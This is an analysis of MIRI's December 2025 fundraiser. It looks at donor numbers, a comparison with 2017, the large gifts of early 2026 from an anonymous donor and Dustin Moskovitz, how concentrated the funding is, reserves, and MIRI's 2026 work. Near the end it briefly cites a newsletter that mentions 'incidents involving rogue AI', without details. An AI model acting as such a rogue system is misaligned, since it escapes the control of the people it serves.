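| Returning | 155 | 62% | $1.12 million | $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | $0.68 million | $3,500 |

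The 50 largest donors, a group small enough for MIRI's leaders to call individually, probably gave most of the money. In 2017, donors who gave less than $5,000 averaged at most about $750 each. Even if the 300 smaller donors of 2025 averaged $1,000, they would have given $300,000 in total, and the other 50 would have averaged about $30,000 each.

MIRI's main question was whether its old supporters would pay for its new work, and the answer was mixed. Returning donors gave more than the whole 2019 fundraiser had raised, but they numbered only 155 of the more than 4,000 people who had given to MIRI since 2000. The absence of the others does not show that they disliked the change of strategy, because many had time to lose touch during six years without a fundraiser and nearly two without a newsletter.

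More than half of the donors were new, as one would hope after a bestseller. If all of them came because of the book, it raised about $685,000 for MIRI before matching. The true figure would be lower if some came for other reasons, and higher if old supporters also gave more because of the book. Either way, this was small next to the $3.2 million MIRI planned to spend on outreach in 2026. Millions of people had seen the authors' interviews, yet the number of donors was about the same as in 2017 and 2018.

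MIRI had missed targets before. In the fall of 2016, it raised $589,248 from 251 donors toward a goal of $750,000, then made up the difference with gifts later that year. The 2019 drive reached 60% of its target, almost the same share as in 2025, but the 2025 shortfall was far larger in dollars, at $2.6 million. With the money raised in 2025, MIRI would have about $13.4 million, enough for 20 months at its median budget. That was more than its old standard of 18 months but less than its new standard of 24.

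### Was it MIRI's largest fundraiser?

MIRI called the drive its largest ever. The only other drive close in size was in December 2017, and it raised $2,504,625. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) gives 358 donors for the 2017 drive, while MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) gives 341. The 2017 total included $300,000 from the poker players who were matching donations that month. US consumer prices rose by about 31% between December 2017 and December 2025, so the two totals are closer after adjusting for inflation.

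| Measure | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total with matching | $2.50 million | $3.40 million |
| Total with matching, in 2025 dollars | $3.28 million | $3.40 million |
| Donations without the main match | $2.20 million | $1.80 million |
| Donations without the main match, in 2025 dollars | $2.89 million | $1.80 million |
| Total as a share of the next year's planned budget | 89% | 43% |

MIRI's claim is therefore correct only if the matching money is counted, and inflation reduces the lead to about 4%. Donors themselves gave considerably more in 2017, and their money covered much more of MIRI's spending because the organization was much smaller then. The donation figures for both years include employers' matching money, so it does not distort the comparison much.

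Vitalik Buterin's gift of $763,970 in 2017, MIRI's best year, accounts for most of the difference in donations between 2017 and 2025. The other donors in 2017 gave $1.44 million, or about $1.89 million in 2025 dollars, and donors in 2025 came within $100,000 of that. MIRI reported no single gift to the 2025 drive on the scale of Buterin's.

MIRI suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices might have reduced donations. This is plausible, since 66% of the 2017 drive, about $1.65 million, came in cryptocurrency, and Bitcoin ended 2025 about 30% below its October peak. But people who had held their coins since the earlier drives were still far richer than before. Ether, the coin Buterin gave, was worth roughly four times as much at the end of 2025 as when he gave it in December 2017. The explanation works only if holders give when prices are rising and hold back when they fall, whatever their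 total wealth. MIRI's history fits that pattern, though the evidence is limited to a few very large gifts in a few good years.

Even if cryptocurrency holders had given as much as they did in 2017, adjusted for inflation, on top of everything MIRI received, the total would have been about $5.6 million, some $430,000 short of the $6 million target. To reach it, MIRI needed a donor willing to give more than anyone had given in any of its year-end drives, and one contacted it in January.

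## The large gifts of early 2026 and MIRI's position since

In January 2026 an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to bring the fundraiser to its goal. Shortly afterward MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. MIRI announced both gifts in June, in the same post as the final results of the December drive.

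In January the drive was about $2.8 million short of its $6 million target by MIRI's first count, and $2.6 million short by its final count. The $2.9 million gift covered the gap on either count, so MIRI reached its target a few weeks late, with one person supplying nearly half of the money.

In 2021 MIRI ranked Vitalik Buterin's $4.4 million as the third-largest contribution its research had received. Moskovitz's gift is larger than any earlier contribution except the $15.6 million in MKR, so Buterin's is now fourth.

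### Whose gift the $10 million was

MIRI credits the gift to Moskovitz by name. In its announcement, MIRI thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund team for the matching grant but does not mention Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025.

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists donors who agreed to be named, supports the same conclusion. On 30 April 2026 it credited Open Philanthropy with $15,925,143. Open Philanthropy had already given more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, so that total cannot include another $10 million. Moskovitz has no entry of his own, but he may not have wanted one.

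The route the money took is less clear. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, do most of their giving through their foundation, Good Ventures, and through donor-advised funds, according to a Forbes India profile of Tuna. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends payments to other charities.) Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the grants. Whichever account the money came from, Moskovitz most likely made this decision himself, outside the process behind the grants of 2016 to 2020.

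MIRI reported no conditions on either gift. Its 2021 announcement included the spending schedule for the MKR, so it would probably have mentioned a similar restriction this time. It also counted the full sums in its reserves, but this is weak evidence because it counted restricted money the same way in 2024.

Moskovitz does not appear to have explained the gift in public, and few people would have predicted it from his earlier remarks. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he had criticized rationalists, the movement that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, for their "decoupling norms", the habit of discussing an idea apart from its social context. He wrote that he could not control the norms of the effective altruism community, "but I can control whether I fuel it". He also stressed that many people who worked at Open Philanthropy disagreed with him. His opinions and the institution's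 grants could therefore differ, and they seem to have differed in the case of the large gift he made in his own name to Yudkowsky's organization.

Tuna's comments to Forbes India only partly fit MIRI's program. She said that managing the risks of AI would require coordination among companies and among countries, which is close to what MIRI's governance team works on. But she also compared AI to nuclear power. She thinks early accidents led governments to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and that this harmed the climate. Someone who regrets that outcome might not want a worldwide halt to AI development.

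Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Forbes India put the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. The couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year so that any large return would go to philanthropy. The halt that MIRI wants would presumably wipe out much of the stake's value, so the gift at least does not serve the couple's financial interest.

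According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution, a new organization that wants to combine automated alignment research with deep theoretical understanding, meanwhile raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That is 16 times what Moskovitz gave MIRI, and it went to the kind of technical research that MIRI thinks has moved too slowly to prevent a catastrophe.

### Whether the drive brought in the large gifts

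The public drive almost certainly helped to bring in the $2.9 million. The donor approached MIRI and offered the money to complete its published goal, choosing a sum close to what was missing. A year earlier, MIRI had asked for donations without setting a target, so a donor could not have offered to complete one. Without a drive, the donor might still have given something, perhaps because of the book.

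MIRI says only that the $10 million arrived shortly after the other gift. It wrote that the January donor "reached out to us" but did not say who made first contact in Moskovitz's case. MIRI could have asked him privately without a public campaign, and he had known of MIRI for years through Open Philanthropy. Either the book or the growing public alarm about AI could have been enough to persuade him.

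One of Moskovitz's older comments suggests how the drive might have mattered. Writing about causes he considered valuable but damaging to their funders' reputations, he hoped for "a more diverse group of actors" to share both the funding and the other burdens. By January, MIRI had about 350 donors, more than half of them new, and a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That would have reassured a donor who disliked being the only backer of a controversial group. This is a guess about his motives, though, and the timing doesn't show that he knew about the drive.

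If the $2.9 million counts toward the drive but the $10 million does not, the drive raised $6.3 million, more than three times what ordinary donors gave. That makes it a good use of a month, even though it had not reached its target by the deadline.

### How few people the money came from

MIRI raised $16.3 million over the winter, well above the $10 million stretch target that had seemed out of reach in December.

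| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0 million | 61% |
| Anonymous donor, January | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund match | $1.6 million | 10% |
| About 350 donors to the drive | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Total | $16.3 million | 100% |

The two large gifts made up 79% of the money, the same share of MIRI's contributions that the two cryptocurrency gifts made up in 2021, a year with no fundraiser. The public campaign therefore had not made MIRI less dependent on one or two people, although it did add some new supporters.

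The list of top contributors shows the same pattern over a longer period. It names 77 supporters who have given in the past five years and who have donated $34.6 million in total since their first gifts. The three largest donors gave 71% of that. The list leaves out the anonymous MKR donor, Moskovitz's gift and probably the January donor. The next table adds them, and combines Moskovitz's gift with Open Philanthropy's grants because the money for both came mainly from him and Tuna.

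| Source | Total given to MIRI |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna, directly and through Open Philanthropy | $25.9 million |
| The anonymous MKR donor, 2017 and 2021 | $16.6 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million |
| The anonymous donor of January 2026 | at least $2.9 million |
| The other 74 recent supporters on the list | $9.9 million |

The totals are approximate because MIRI credits donors with any matching money their gifts brought in, and the table omits past supporters and anyone who gave less than $5,000. Even so, two sources have supplied about two thirds of the $64 million. The MKR donor was arguably MIRI's largest supporter before 2026, but Moskovitz and Tuna have since given more.

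Their support stopped once before, after 2021, and MIRI's contributions collapsed the next year. If it stops again, the 350 donors who gave in December would cover less than three months of each year's spending at the $8 million budget, assuming they gave the same amount every year and nobody matched it.

### Whether MIRI's reserves tripled

MIRI wrote that the winter's donations had "roughly tripled" its reserves. It had expected to hold $10 million without the drive, and adding the $16.3 million makes $26.3 million, or 2.6 times as much. The reserves would have exactly tripled if MIRI would otherwise have held about $8.2 million. It may have had that little, because its forecast for the end of 2024 was about $1 million too high, but an error of the same size would only raise the multiple to 2.8.

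The sum also leaves out MIRI's spending in 2026. At $8 million a year, MIRI would have spent about $4 million by the time it announced the gifts, leaving about $22 million. So "roughly tripled" describes the money MIRI had raised but overstates what it held that June.

At MIRI's $8 million budget, the $26.3 million would last 3.3 years, well beyond its rule of holding two years' reserves. Without Moskovitz's gift, MIRI would have had $16.3 million, almost exactly the reserve it had set out to raise. With it, MIRI could hold a larger reserve or spend faster.

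The surplus is smaller than it looks because a reserve has to cover future years. The next table shows what MIRI would hold at the end of 2026 at different spending rates, excluding investment returns and new donations.

| Spending in 2026 | Reserves at the end of 2026 | Two more years at that rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $18.3 million | $16 million | +$2.3 million |
| $8.8 million | $17.5 million | $17.6 million | about zero |
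| $10 million | $16.3 million | $20 million | –$3.7 million |

MIRI could therefore spend about 10% more than its median budget and still have two years of reserves at the end of 2026. A year of investment returns like 2024's would raise that spending limit to a little over $9 million. If MIRI spent $10 million or more, the upper end of its forecasts, it would fall below its own two-year standard within a year of receiving the second-largest gift in its history.

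Nate Soares's view of the danger from AI gives a rough idea of the risk of holding this much money. In an interview published on 21 October 2026, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, a 50% risk is about 7% a year, so a dollar that MIRI sets aside for two years would have a 13% chance of never being spent.

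Soares has not paid into his own retirement account for ten years. This is consistent with MIRI keeping a reserve, because at the same yearly risk, money saved for 30 years would have an almost 90% chance of going unused. The 13% is a modest loss if the reserve lets MIRI hire people who would otherwise refuse the job. The loss is larger if early work does more good than late work, as MIRI's argument for urgency implies.

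### What MIRI did in 2026

MIRI had begun recruiting before either large gift arrived. According to a list of its posts cached by Longterm Wiki, it advertised communications jobs on 10 December 2025, while the fundraiser was still running. By 19 March 2026 the communications team had grown from 5 people to 13, according to MIRI's newsletter (MIRI, 2026).

MIRI has not published what the new staff cost. If each costs $150,000 a year including benefits, eight cost $1.2 million a year. MIRI's December budget allowed $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff across the whole organization. Some of the eight started partway through the year, so the hiring may have stayed within the 2026 budget. It will probably raise spending in 2027.

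The governance team recruited differently. *Announcing* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025), published on 16 December under forum names, invited applications for an eight-week research fellowship in the spring or summer. One of the fellowship's main aims was to find full-time staff. An eight-week trial is an inexpensive way to judge people in a field where few applicants have a track record, though it fills jobs more slowly.

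MIRI's largest new project was a news service called AI StopWatch, which publishes commentary seven days a week, daily digests and a podcast. It covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its 30 June newsletter, explained that people who do not yet worry about extinction might come for the other subjects and then become more open to MIRI's views on the long-term danger.

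StopWatch is only partly consistent with what MIRI had told donors. In its December appeal, MIRI (2025) promised to respond more to the news, but it also expected to produce less new content and to help other people use what it already had. A daily outlet needs a permanent staff and competes with many newsletters that already cover AI. MIRI called StopWatch an experiment and gave no readership figures at the launch, so donors cannot yet tell how well it is working.

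MIRI kept more closely to the December plan with *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March. The film includes interviews with two MIRI staff members, but MIRI had no part in making it. MIRI urged supporters to buy tickets and said it might help pay for people to book whole theaters. The filmmakers told MIRI that the film sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days, more than an average documentary sells in its whole run. MIRI thought this was short of a "critical mass".

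The governance team wrote six papers for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. It also rewrote two earlier reports in plain language. One compares four ways the world could respond to AI that is close to surpassing people, and concludes that only a halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The other is the sample treaty. This was a respectable half-year for an organization that had faced complaints about a thin record in 2024, although much of the work began before the new money came.

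By autumn, events were more in line with MIRI's message. Its newsletter "Meeting the moment", published between mid-September and early November, opened with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents involving rogue AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, who had worked in research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, accused them of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety.

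MIRI used the new interest to spread its ideas. It gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book, and Aaron Scher of the governance team published a statement that Malo Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

### No fundraiser by early December 2026

MIRI does not seem to be holding a fundraiser this winter. On 3 December 2026, none of the six newest posts on its updates page announced one. MIRI could still start one late, but it opened its 2025 drive on 1 December and its 2019 drive on 2 December.

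People can still give through the donation page, and a few do. MIRI had counted 4,813 contributors in its history by 1 May and 4,872 by 4 November, an increase of 59. The December 2025 drive attracted more than three times as many new donors in one month.

Skipping a fundraising drive when reserves are ample fits what MIRI did in December 2024. It gives other groups less competition for donors who care about AI risk while the subject is constantly in the news. But MIRI has had little time to turn the donors it gained in 2025 into regular ones, and most of its earlier supporters did not return after the last long gap between fundraisers.

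The large gifts have probably postponed the next appeal by a year or two. If MIRI keeps spending $8 million a year and raises nothing more, it will have $10.3 million at the end of 2027, almost the same as it expected to have when it opened the 2025 drive. At $10 million a year, it would have $6.3 million.
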